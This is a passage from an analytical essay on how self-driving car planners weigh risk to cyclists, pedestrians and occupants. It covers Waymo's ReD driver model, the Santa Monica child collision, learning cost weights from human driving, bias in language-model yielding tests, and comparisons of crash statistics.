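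Sudden braking can also injure people inside the car. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, a company that employs test drivers for Waymo reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after a car braked for no known reason. Test drivers at Zoox described cars that braked for debris that wasn't there. A planner that brakes whenever a child might run into the road shifts some of the danger to its passengers and the people in the car behind.

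### Modelling surprise

Researchers can study how attentive drivers react to unexpected events instead of listing what to expect. These reactions are hard to measure outside a laboratory. An experimenter can start a clock when a light comes on, but when a cyclist on a road drifts, looks over a shoulder and then turns, there may be no single moment at which the danger began.

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes a way of timing drivers' responses that Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo proposed in 2022. Timing starts when the driver first sees something that conflicts with their expectations. The driver then gathers surprising evidence until there is enough to justify a response. In information theory, the surprise of an event is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the observer had given it. A one-in-two event carries one bit of surprise, and a one-in-a-thousand event carries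 about ten.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why expectations matter. Suppose a driver brakes once the odds that a child is running into the road reach 9 to 1, and each tenth of a second spent watching a shape emerge from behind a van multiplies the odds by ten. A driver who initially puts the chance of a child at 1 in 1,000 needs about 0.40 seconds before braking. A driver who has just seen a ball and puts the chance at 1 in 20 needs about 0.22 seconds. At 30 km/h, the second driver starts braking about 1.4 metres earlier. That driver has probably already slowed down, which helps even more.

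Waymo built a model of a human driver on this idea and called it NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It estimates when such a driver would start to react. In June, Waymo (2026) announced an extension called ReD, or Reference Driver, which also models how the driver's beliefs change and whether the driver brakes, swerves or does both. Waymo uses ReD to judge how well its own cars avoid crashes.

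The research behind ReD is *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026). It uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience that people act to keep what happens close to what they expect. Drivers expect not to crash, so they choose actions that make a crash less likely, and they look around when they are unsure what others will do.

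Schumann and colleagues tested the model on three situations: the car ahead brakes, an oncoming vehicle drifts across the line, and another vehicle fails to yield at a junction. They report that the model reproduces many known findings about how people avoid collisions. All three situations involve only vehicles, so they provide little evidence about how drivers react to a child. Four of the seven researchers worked at Waymo, though the company has released the research code for non-commercial use. Outside experts want more independent access to the benchmark, according to Particle News' *Waymo and TU Delft publish Reference Driver to model human precrash behavior*.

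Waymo describes the ReD model as a "careful and competent" driver, which is nearly the wording of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. The model could help to define that standard, because researchers can measure how a driver reacts to a surprise. But it can't fully settle the standard, because how fast the driver should have been going beforehand depends partly on how much delay people will accept to protect a child they can't see.

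### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), Waymo said the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Police said that, based on preliminary information, the child had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. The child stood up and walked to the pavement, and Waymo later reported minor injuries.

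Waymo said its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Jalopnik's *Waymo Hits Child Near Elementary School* quotes this comparison with some scepticism, and adds that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 times the previous year when Waymos illegally passed stopped school buses.

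If the car and the imagined human driver both brake at 7 m/s² from 17 mph, a rough calculation shows that the car hits the child at 6 mph instead of 14 mph because it starts braking about 0.3 seconds earlier. Software that monitors the road continuously could plausibly react that much sooner, and a child hit at 6 mph is likely to be hurt far less than one hit at 14 mph.

However, the comparison seems to start the human at the same 17 mph, and a careful driver might have been going slower. If the child had appeared at the same distance, a car doing about 16 mph would have stopped just short. Even the human, with slower reactions, would have stopped in time from about 13 mph. These estimates are rough because they assume steady braking and ignore how far the child would have moved. But they suggest that driving a few miles an hour slower before the child appeared could have mattered as much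 as reacting faster afterwards.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of the crash. Its notice records that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby (NHTSA, 2026). The agency wants to determine whether the car drove with appropriate caution in those conditions (EVMagz, 2026).

The 2017 version of RSS would probably clear the car, since the car could assume that no hidden pedestrian would run out. The German exceptions are less favourable to the car because they don't let drivers rely on children to use the crosswalk, and the children already on the street were a good reason to expect another behind the SUV. Waymo says that ReD, unlike many older models, can represent a driver who anticipates danger and avoids the conflict altogether. Running it on the approach to the school,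 not only from the moment the child appeared, would show what speed a careful and competent driver is supposed to have chosen.

### People who fall

Most predictions of where people will go assume they will stay upright. In an emergency, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) assumes a pedestrian will continue in a straight line. Someone who trips moves differently, without choosing to.

In August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with her father, Ben Fisher. He said a Waymo stopped within 13 feet of her and nearly ran her over, but Waymo maintained that the car would not have hit her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). The two accounts may not contradict each other. Thirteen feet (about four metres) is plenty of room if the car was already moving slowly, but very little if it had been braking hard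 from 30 mph. Fisher also had no way of knowing whether the car had detected his daughter.

A Waymo patent application for detecting such falls became public in November 2026. The company had filed it in July, according to road.cc's *New patent enables driverless taxis to brake or swerve* (2026). It describes using cameras and laser sensors to read a person's posture, so that the car can recognise a falling pedestrian or cyclist and respond. A patent application doesn't show that the method works or that any car uses it. The cycling website also pointed out Waymo had said months earlier that avoiding cycle lanes was "too high a bar".

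The idea would be useful when a car overtakes a cyclist. A gap of 1.5 metres is generous while the cyclist stays upright, but an adult who falls towards the car can land with their head close to its wheels. At 30 mph, recognising the fall 0.3 seconds sooner gives the car another four metres to brake. If it swerves instead, it may move towards an oncoming car, and the planner has to weigh one person's risk against another's in less time than usual.

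Posture could also help predict what people who haven't fallen will do. A driver notices that a man at the kerb is swaying or that a girl is leaning forward to run, and slows down without being able to say exactly which details of their posture were the warning. An engineer would struggle to write down which angles of the knees and shoulders matter, so software would probably have to learn them from recordings of real people, and recordings of people falling in front of cars are rare.

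## Learning the balance from human driving

Translation software improved greatly once programmers stopped writing grammar rules and let it learn from examples. Goodall compared ethics to translation in 2014 because people also struggle to put their ethics into rules. For driving, this would mean recording people on the road and letting software learn how they balance risk.

### Copying actions and inferring weights

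In imitation learning, engineers record what is around a car and how its driver responds, then adjust a neural network until its steering and speed match the driver's as closely as possible. An early example, ALVINN at Carnegie Mellon University, learned to steer from two minutes of human driving.

The simplest way of copying human drivers can produce driving that no human chose. If half the drivers on a road stay behind a cyclist and half move two metres across to pass, a network trained to minimise its average squared error will move one metre across and pass the cyclist closely. Newer networks avoid this by predicting several possible paths, each with a probability.

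Small errors also build up. A slight steering mistake puts the car somewhere human drivers rarely go, so the network has few examples to follow and its next mistake is likely to be larger. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, researchers at Waymo, ran into this problem in *ChauffeurNet* (2018), where thirty million examples of good driving were not enough to teach their network to handle complex situations. They added artificial examples in which the car had strayed from its path, some ending in collisions, and penalised the network for the bad outcomes.

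Inverse reinforcement learning infers the weights that would explain what drivers do. It assumes drivers mostly choose low-cost paths and searches for the cost function that makes their recorded choices most likely. The result has the same form as the Munich planner's cost function, but its weights come from drivers' behaviour. People can read those weights, and a planner can apply them on streets where nobody has recorded any driving.

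Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced the standard form in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) and used it to explain the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh:

P(path) = exp(−J(path)) / Σ exp(−J(k))

J = w₁ · f₁ + w₂ · f₂ + …

Each f measures one feature of a path, such as travel time, and each w is the weight on that feature. The sum in the first formula runs over every path k the driver could have taken. Each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.7, so drivers usually take a low-cost path but sometimes take a high-cost one.

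### The price of half a metre

An example with invented figures shows how this recovers a price. Drivers come up behind a cyclist and have two options. They can pass at once and leave one metre of room, or wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic and leave a metre and a half. The cost function has a weight w_t on each second of delay and a weight w_c on each metre of clearance given up. If the wait is T seconds, then

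ln(share who wait / share who pass at once) = 0.5 · w_c − T · w_t

Researchers film three places where the wait differs.

| Wait for a gap | Share of drivers who wait | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 73% | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 0 |
| 20 seconds | 12% | −2 |

Between the first two places, five more seconds of delay lower the logarithm by 1, so w_t is 0.2. At ten seconds the two options have equal penalties. Half a metre less clearance therefore adds a penalty of 2, the same as ten seconds of delay, so w_c is 4. Dividing 4 by 0.2 gives 20 seconds per metre, which means these drivers will wait ten seconds to give a cyclist another half a metre. As a check, the formula correctly predicts the 12% at the third place.

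The trade-off depends only on the ratio of the weights, while their size measures how consistently people choose. If both weights were twice as large, drivers would still split evenly at ten seconds, but 88% of them would wait at five.

With these weights, a planner that always takes the best-scoring path matches the drivers' average trade-off but treats cyclists more uniformly than the drivers did. It waits every time the delay is under ten seconds and never when it is longer. Among the human drivers, 27% passed at once when the wait was only five seconds, and 12% waited even when it was twenty.

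### Why a close pass is hard to interpret

The example puts a value on clearance, which is not the same as risk. Drivers respond to the danger they perceive, so their choices reveal only the product of the weight they give an injury and how likely they think it is.

Suppose the closer pass adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing the cyclist. A driver who will wait at most ten seconds to avoid that risk values the cyclist's life at ten million seconds of her own time, or about 116 days. If the added chance is one in 100 million, the same driver values it at about 32 years. The official American figures imply 81 years. She drives the same way in both cases, and her own estimate of the added chance may differ from both.

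Recordings contain too few crashes to show which probability is right. A million close passes without a collision would show only that the true rate is probably below about three in a million. Goodall calculates from American figures for 2009 that one vehicle was in a crash for every 160,000 miles driven, and one was in a fatal crash for every 65 million. Even a recording of a fatal crash would reveal little about the driver's weights, because hardly any drivers crash by choice.

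A close pass can also come from a driver who misjudged the gap or never looked. Suppose one driver in five doesn't notice the cyclist and carries on, while the rest choose as in the table. The share who wait falls to 58% at five seconds and 40% at ten. The same calculation then suggests that drivers accept about seven seconds of delay, instead of ten, for half a metre of clearance, although everyone who saw the cyclist cared as much as before. The fitted formula would predict that 13% of drivers wait at the third place, where the true share is now just under 10%. With a large dataset, researchers could therefore detect that the model was wrong, but they couldn't tell why.

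Filming drivers' eyes can show which of them looked, and testing how well they judge distance can show how often they overestimate the room they are leaving. Most traffic recordings are made from outside the car and include neither measurement.

The same difficulty arises at pedestrian crossings. A University of Texas at Austin team recorded more than 1,000 hours of video at two junctions, capturing over 20,000 crossings and more than 3,000 direct interactions between drivers and pedestrians. According to *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, drivers yielded less to people who were male, Black or appeared to lack secure housing. The same groups were more likely to break the rules when crossing. Software trained on these recordings could learn to respond to the rule-breaking, the person's appearance or both. The researchers warn that training on biased data could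 encode existing disparities, though this warning is not based on measurements of any car.

### Experiments with human preferences

Some researchers have tried to infer how much a driver cares about others. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues did so in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), using a measure from social psychology called social value orientation. They describe each driver by an angle φ:

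utility = cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (other driver's reward)

A driver with an angle of 0 degrees is purely selfish, and one at 45 degrees counts their own and others' rewards equally. The software estimates the angle from how the driver moves, then uses it to predict what the driver will do next. On recorded American motorway traffic, this reduced errors in the predicted paths by 25%. Better predictions are useful to a planner, but they don't prove that the angle measures concern for others, because a driver who slows to let someone merge may only be afraid of a crash.

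For the much larger study *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo researchers trained networks on 500,000 hours of driving to predict the movements of road users and plan the car's own. Performance improved steadily with more computing power, including in simulations where the network's choices affected what happened next. The researchers also looked at training on the recorded movements of other vehicles around the car. This would greatly increase the supply of examples, but would also include unsafe driving, such as passing cyclists too closely.

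In the same year, Waymo released a dataset that includes people's judgement as well as their driving. *WOD-E2E* (2025) contains 4,021 short recordings of rare situations, about 12 hours in all. For each scene, human raters score several paths the car could take, and a planner does well if its path is close to one they scored highly. This avoids treating the recorded driver's choice as the only right answer. It also gives raters time to think, which the driver didn't have. But the scores cover driving quality in general, so they don't isolate how much risk one person should bear for another.

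An experiment from Delft University of Technology shows that a match with human averages can be misleading. According to ZDNet Korea's *챗GPT가 운전대를 잡으면…한 대는 겁쟁이, 한 대는 폭주족 됐다* (2026), researchers put two general-purpose language models with no special training in driving in simulated cars at a junction where two roads merge and neither car has priority. They wanted to find out whether the models could simulate human drivers in safety tests of automated vehicles.

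| Driver | Average gap when merging | Share of runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.85 metres | 2.83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.84 metres | 25.45% |
| o3 | 9.28 metres | 0% |

Gemini's average gap was within a centimetre of the human average, but it crashed about nine times as often as human drivers. People hesitate to go first when the other car is approaching fast, whereas Gemini did the opposite and o3 showed no significant response to the other car's speed. Removing the record of earlier acceleration plans from the prompt made o3 behave more like human drivers, but Gemini still collided in 16.36% of runs.

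The merging task was very simple, and each model had only about a hundred runs, compared with 962 for humans. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the warning applies to any planner trained on human driving. A planner could leave cyclists the same average gap as people do and still leave far too little room on the passes where it matters.

### The report about bad habits

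In September 2026, a story circulated that driving software was picking up human faults. AutoSpies' *AI Is Learning Bad Habits From Human Drivers* (2026), taken from the motoring site CarBuzz, describes a driver who is tempted to keep going when somebody steps onto a crossing, and suggests that the type of pedestrian may affect the decision. It doesn't name a study, but the source is probably a King's College London paper that appeared that month. Eight days later, AutoSpies linked to that paper directly in *UK Study Claims Autonomous Vehicles Consider Race, Age, Disabilities And Gender* (2026).

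In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose AI models whether a car should stop. Some developers have proposed using such models to drive because they already contain a lot of everyday knowledge. The study involved no vehicles, and none of the models had learned to drive from recordings of drivers.

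For the models that read text, the researchers turned photographs from cars into 3,157 written scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added a description of the pedestrian and left everything else unchanged. Three of the four models stopped nearly every time. The fourth, Qwen-3, stopped 92% of the time when the scene gave no gender, 61% when the pedestrian was described as female, and 10% when the pedestrian was described as paralysed. All four models stopped less often for pedestrians described as paralysed, but the wording may have affected this result, because the same scene described the person as starting to cross.

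Photographs can't be changed as neatly, so the test for models that read images was weaker. Each model first estimated whether the pedestrian wanted to cross and whether the car needed to stop. Where it answered yes to both, the researchers asked it separately whether the car should stop and what sort of person the pedestrian was. The models often contradicted themselves, typically saying that the car should stop in only 1% to 30% of these cases. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7% of the people it classed as having fair white skin and for none of those it classed as having very dark skin. These groups are the models' own guesses, and the photographs may also differ in light, distance or background.

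The models' biases didn't consistently match those of human drivers. SPHINX, another of the image models, stopped for about 20% of the people it classed as Black and 10% of those it classed as white, the reverse of the pattern among drivers in Portland. If the models had simply learned the habits of American drivers, they should have shown the same biases more often.

The researchers recorded only the answer to which the model gave the higher probability. This may exaggerate some differences, because a change from 51% to 49% in favour of stopping counted as a complete change of decision. Most of the models were also small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, partly because larger ones would be hard to run in a car. Still, mentioning a person's gender should not change whether a car stops, and for Qwen-3 it clearly did. Yoldas and colleagues found that models tended to stop more often when they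 had no information about who the pedestrian was, so removing such details before the model decides might help. Age would need to be an exception, since drivers are supposed to take extra care around children.

The road safety organisation Johanna.be came closer to real driving when it tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which needs constant human supervision, in Belgium. In *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, Landymore (2026) reports that the system averaged 44 km/h in 55% of the 30 km/h zones and repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it. In *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, Woodard (2026) joked that the system was becoming more like a human driver.

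The resemblance doesn't show that Tesla's software learned these faults from people. The car displayed the wrong speed limit in 90% of the zones and never displayed the right one on the six cycle streets. It may have been speeding because it misread the rules, just as a human driver may pass too closely after misjudging a gap. It was otherwise fairly courteous, often giving way to pedestrians and cyclists without being forced to, which also suggests that indifference to them was not the main problem.

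### Learned driving inside written limits

Developers rarely let a learned planner drive without limits. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), published a year before Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's researchers divided driving into two parts. Learning determines what the car should try to do, such as which vehicle to let in first. A conventional planner then finds a path that achieves this within hard, hand-written constraints. The researchers argued that learning alone would struggle with rare accidents, because a penalty large enough to prevent them makes training unstable.

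Waymo has also combined imitation of human drivers with written goals. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) compares a planner trained only to imitate people with one that also earned a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The training used more than 100,000 miles of city driving. By Goodall's figures, a human driver would on average have less than one crash of any kind in that distance, so a planner could learn almost nothing about crashes from imitation alone. In the most difficult test scenarios, the planner with the added reward failed over 38% less often. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model at the centre of Waymo's present system and a separate onboard layer that checks the paths the model proposes.

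The chip company Nvidia supplies driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In it, a learned network turns sensor data into a path, and a conventional system running alongside checks the network. Wayve, a London company, also builds its driving software around a single learned network, and has published more about what that network can do than about any fixed limits on it.

Written limits of this kind exclude the worst manoeuvres but leave most of the balance to learning. For example, a limit that forbids passing a cyclist with less than a metre of room would exclude only about one in 17 of the passes in the Melbourne recordings. Whether the car left 1.1 metres or 1.8 would still depend on what the network had learned from the remaining passes.

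None of these documents states how much added danger to somebody else the car will accept to protect a cyclist. An older design, ChauffeurNet, shows why this matters. Its penalty for collisions depended on how much the car's predicted position overlapped with other road users on a map seen from above. Every occupied square counted the same, whether it contained part of a lorry or part of a pedestrian. Because a pedestrian covers far fewer squares, hitting one could incur a smaller penalty than hitting a lorry. Other parts of the training worked against this, since human drivers avoid pedestrians, and nothing suggests that Waymo's cars use this penalty today. But its designers probably didn't intend to rank anyone's safety this way, and a reader would discover the difference only by studying the formula.

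### Goodall's three phases

Goodall expected that neither rules nor learning would be enough. In 2014 he proposed introducing them in three phases, as the technology became available.

The first phase would rely on rules that almost everyone accepts, such as that an injury is better than a death and that vulnerable road users come first. Developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would agree on the rules openly, so that manufacturers couldn't quietly favour their own passengers. If the rules conflicted or didn't cover a situation, the car would brake and try to avoid a collision.

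This has happened only in part. Planners have written limits, and Germany has written the priority of human life into law, but companies set most of the working limits themselves. Mobileye asked regulators to choose the numbers in its formulas, which is close to what Goodall wanted, but the IEEE standard left such numbers open.

In the second phase, a neural network would learn from simulations and recordings of crashes and near-crashes. People would take as much time as they needed to score the possible responses as more or less ethical. The rules from the first phase would remain as boundaries. Goodall wanted scores because copying drivers risks teaching software what people do instead of what they believe is right. For example, a driver might push another car into oncoming traffic to save himself, but few people would want software to learn from that.

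Planners now learn on a scale that Goodall could hardly have expected, and within boundaries, but the ethical scores are mostly missing. Waymo's raters come closest because they judge possible paths without time pressure, though they rate the quality of the driving rather than its ethics. Geisslinger's survey did ask people how to divide risk, but it was small and didn't involve real traffic. Planners therefore still learn how much room to give cyclists mostly from human driving, the source Goodall warned about.

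The third phase would make the system explain its decisions in ordinary language. Goodall thought such explanations essential after a crash, because engineers can't reliably correct a decision they don't understand. He also worried that a company could hide a preference for its own passengers inside a neural network, where it might be discovered only through years of crash statistics.

Driving models can now produce such explanations. Wayve's LINGO-2, announced in 2024, comments on its actions as it drives, and Wayve has tested it on public roads. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes out a chain of reasons before it plans a path. Its developers report that it plans up to 12% better in difficult cases than a version that only predicts paths.

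A fluent explanation may still be wrong about why the car moved. A model could output that it is slowing for a cyclist when it is actually reacting to a shadow on the road. Nvidia's researchers had to train specifically for agreement between the stated reasons and the chosen path. Even perfect agreement wouldn't resolve Goodall's worry about hidden preferences. "Moving left to give the cyclist room" can accurately describe a manoeuvre without revealing how much danger to the oncoming driver the planner would allow. An investigator could find this out by changing the scene a little at a time, for instance by bringing the oncoming car closer, and recording when the planner no longer moves the car left.

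## Comparing the machine's balance with the human one

Automated vehicles can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still divide the remaining danger less evenly among road users. Suppose crashes in a town injure 100 people a year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot, and then automated vehicles replace the human drivers.

| | Injuries before | Injuries after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 80 | 8 | −90% |
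| Pedestrians | 20 | 10 | −50% |
| Total | 100 | 18 | −82% |
| Pedestrians' share | 20% | 56% | |

Everyone is safer, but pedestrians now suffer more than half of the injuries. That alone doesn't make the change unfair. No pedestrian has reason to want the old drivers back, and the pedestrian share would fall if the cars injured more of their own passengers. Pedestrians would have a better complaint if the company had rejected weights that would have spared five more of them but injured two more people in cars. The table can't show whether this happened, because it covers only one planner.

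The share can also rise for reasons unrelated to the planner's choices. Driverless taxis often travel empty between rides. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger found that 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos in their crash sample had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so injuries to people in cars fall even if the software drives exactly as a person would.

### Crashes by type of road user

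Waymo's own researchers have written the main series of comparisons with human drivers. A peer-reviewed study in that series, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than the human benchmark. The largest total reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

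Waymo has since extended the figures to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table counts crashes in which anybody was hurt. The human column shows how many crashes Waymo would expect from average drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals are rough calculations from the number of Waymo crashes and ignore any error in the human benchmark.

| Crashes involving | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
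|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| A cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| A motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Anyone | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% | 79–85% |

On these figures, the distribution moved the opposite way from the one in the invented town. Crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists fell from about 20% of all injury crashes to 13%. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, and they now make up nearly half of the total. This pattern could come from a planner that brakes early for pedestrians at some risk to the people behind, or from human drivers who follow Waymos as carelessly as they follow other vehicles.

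Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, provide a more independent check. They read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They compared Waymo's crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways.

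| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Waymo's rate relative to humans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 4.2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| A cyclist | 2.5 | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| A motorcyclist | 2.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |
| Anyone | 203 | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |

The overall 68% reduction in crash rate is well supported, but the results for each type of road user are too imprecise to show much. For cyclists, the data are compatible with a crash rate anywhere from 62% below the human rate to almost four times the human rate.

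The study is also a preprint submitted to a journal, and it isn't fully independent. Waymo supplied the mileage data, the operators wrote the crash reports, and two of the three authors had worked with Waymo researchers to write guidelines for such comparisons.

The two sets of figures differ on cyclists partly because they use different human benchmarks. Waymo's benchmark works out at 0.24 injury crashes with cyclists per million miles, while the IIHS one is 0.05 reported crashes of any severity. Waymo's adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported raises its benchmark by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from location. Waymo adjusts its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive, while the IIHS figure covers whole urban areas, including suburbs where there may be few cyclists.

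At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have about 14 reported crashes with cyclists in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's nine injury crashes would be about a third fewer, not 86% fewer, and chance could explain the difference. At the same rate, human drivers would have 23 crashes with pedestrians, compared with Waymo's seven, which is still a large reduction. The evidence that Waymos are safer for cyclists therefore depends heavily on the location adjustment, while the evidence for pedestrians depends on it much less. The adjustment is reasonable, since a fair comparison needs streets with similar numbers of cyclists.

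None of this applies to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco and found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hailing drivers, while Cruise crashed considerably more often. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Other operators publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

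Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, works around the missing mileage data by comparing the types of crashes automated vehicles have rather than how many they have. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, automated vehicles were the rear vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were the front vehicle. Among human drivers the two counts are equal, because every such crash has one front and one rear vehicle. The single-author preprint has no separate results for pedestrians or cyclists, so it can't fill the gap in the IIHS results.

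### What crash counts can't reveal

Suppose one planner leaves cyclists 1.1 metres of room and reacts quickly when they swerve, while another leaves 1.6 metres but reacts slowly. Both hit one cyclist per million passes, so their crash records are the same, even though the first gives cyclists less room to save its passengers time and relies on fast braking to avoid hitting them. Better sensors could halve either planner's collisions without changing any of its weights.

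Some crashes involve no relevant choice by the planner. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The death belongs in the statistics, but investigators can learn almost nothing from it about how much weight the planner gives a motorcyclist's safety.

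The comparison leaves out other crashes that might be highly relevant. Waymo counts only collisions in which something touched its car, because police records omit human-driven cars that were not touched. This keeps the comparison fair, but it would exclude a crash in which an oncoming driver swerved away from an overtaking Waymo and hit a tree. Anyone who wants to know whether a planner protects cyclists by shifting danger to oncoming drivers would need data on such crashes.

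Jang found that automated vehicles were often standing still when another vehicle hit them. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, this was true of 65% of automated vehicles, compared with 6% of human-driven ones in the same position. Some of the stationary automated vehicles may have stopped for a pedestrian, and others may have been blocking a lane because the software could not handle the situation, but the crash type is the same in both cases.

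Written crash reports could in principle show which vehicle struck the other, but the automated vehicles' operators write them. Jang used a language model to sort the reports. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle. The model recognised only seven of these, apparently because it followed the operator's framing. Human readers may be less easily misled, but they have to work from the same text.

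### Measuring room and speed

Researchers can observe the balance more directly by measuring how much room automated vehicles leave and how fast they pass. Several companies have published recordings from car sensors that track nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The recordings also capture human drivers passing cyclists on the same streets, which allows a close comparison. Researchers would have to confirm that software was driving the car, because test cars often carry a person who can take over.

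A Melbourne study measured passing distances with sensors on volunteers' bicycles. Cyclists in San Francisco or Phoenix could do the same to compare driverless taxis with ordinary traffic, without relying on the companies' data.

Comparing passing distances takes far less driving than comparing crashes. If passing distances typically vary by about 40 centimetres, 250 passes by human drivers and 250 by automated cars would usually be enough to detect an average difference of 10 centimetres. Detecting a 20% difference in injury crashes with cyclists, even at Waymo's higher benchmark, would take about 800 million miles, roughly three times what the fleet had driven by June 2026.

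Average distance alone would not show how a planner balances two people's safety. Researchers also need to record what happens when giving one person more room takes it from another, as in these invented figures:

| Room left for the cyclist | Nothing coming | Car coming the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1.6 metres | 1.1 metres |
| Automated vehicle | 1.6 metres | 1.5 metres |

Human drivers and the automated vehicle leave a cyclist similar room when the road is otherwise empty. When a car approaches, human drivers reduce that gap by half a metre, and the automated vehicle reduces it by 10 centimetres. If the lanes are equally wide, the automated vehicle passes the oncoming car 40 centimetres closer than human drivers do. Whether that is better depends on both vehicles' speeds and on how badly a collision would hurt each person.

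Waiting behind cyclists can distort these measurements. Suppose human drivers pass 90 of every 100 cyclists they approach, while the software passes only the 50 who are easiest to pass. The software's average gap will look generous even if human drivers leave just as much room in those 50 cases. Researchers therefore have to record every approach to a cyclist, including those in which the car stays behind.

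Leaving a cyclist the same gap doesn't mean posing the same risk. If two cars pass at the same speed and both leave 1.2 metres, the one that reacts a third of a second sooner is safer. A company could use that advantage to reduce the danger to cyclists, or it could have its cars pass more closely and keep the danger the same. Measuring both clearance and reaction time would show which it had chosen. Cyclists may still find a close pass frightening even if the car reacts quickly.

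### The same scene for people and software

In a driving simulator, researchers can hold everything constant except one road user, which never happens in recorded traffic. They test people and the planner in the same simulated scene, bringing an oncoming car closer until the planner, or half the people, will no longer overtake a cyclist. Then they change one road user and repeat the test.

Suppose people overtake when an oncoming car is at least nine seconds away, and the software requires eleven. This difference might only mean that the software is more cautious in general. If the researchers replace the car with a motorcycle, and people still accept nine seconds while the software now requires fourteen, the change suggests that the software gives more weight than people do to the rider's greater vulnerability. The researchers would still have to rule out that the software required a longer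 gap because its estimate of the motorcycle's speed was less certain.

Drivers in a simulator know that nobody can get hurt, so they may take chances they would avoid on a road. The simulated road users also have to react, unlike those in the Munich and Eindhoven tests. Otherwise, the planner will look worse than it is at manoeuvres that depend on cooperation. Finally, the company has to give researchers access to its planner, or at least run their scenes and publish all the results.

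De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) proposed a broader test in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*. A human driving test is short because examiners presume that candidates have the common sense to handle situations it doesn't cover. De Freitas and colleagues argue that examiners should not presume this of automated vehicles, so the vehicles' tests must cover common sense too. They prefer this approach to trolley problems, which have given engineers little practical help.

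A commonsense test of how a planner shares risk between road users might start with a fallen branch across a lane with a solid centre line, then add an approaching car, a cyclist alongside or a child on the verge. The right action changes each time, so a planner that had memorised one answer would fail. Examiners would have to keep writing new scenes, because developers will train on any that become public.

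Such a test is good at catching absurd driving, like crossing into the path of an oncoming car to give a cyclist a few more centimetres. It is less suited to choosing between two sensible planners when one gives cyclists' safety twice as much weight as the other, because both could pass every scene. If the examiners used a stricter pass mark to separate them, they would be setting the weight themselves.

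### Whether human drivers are the right target

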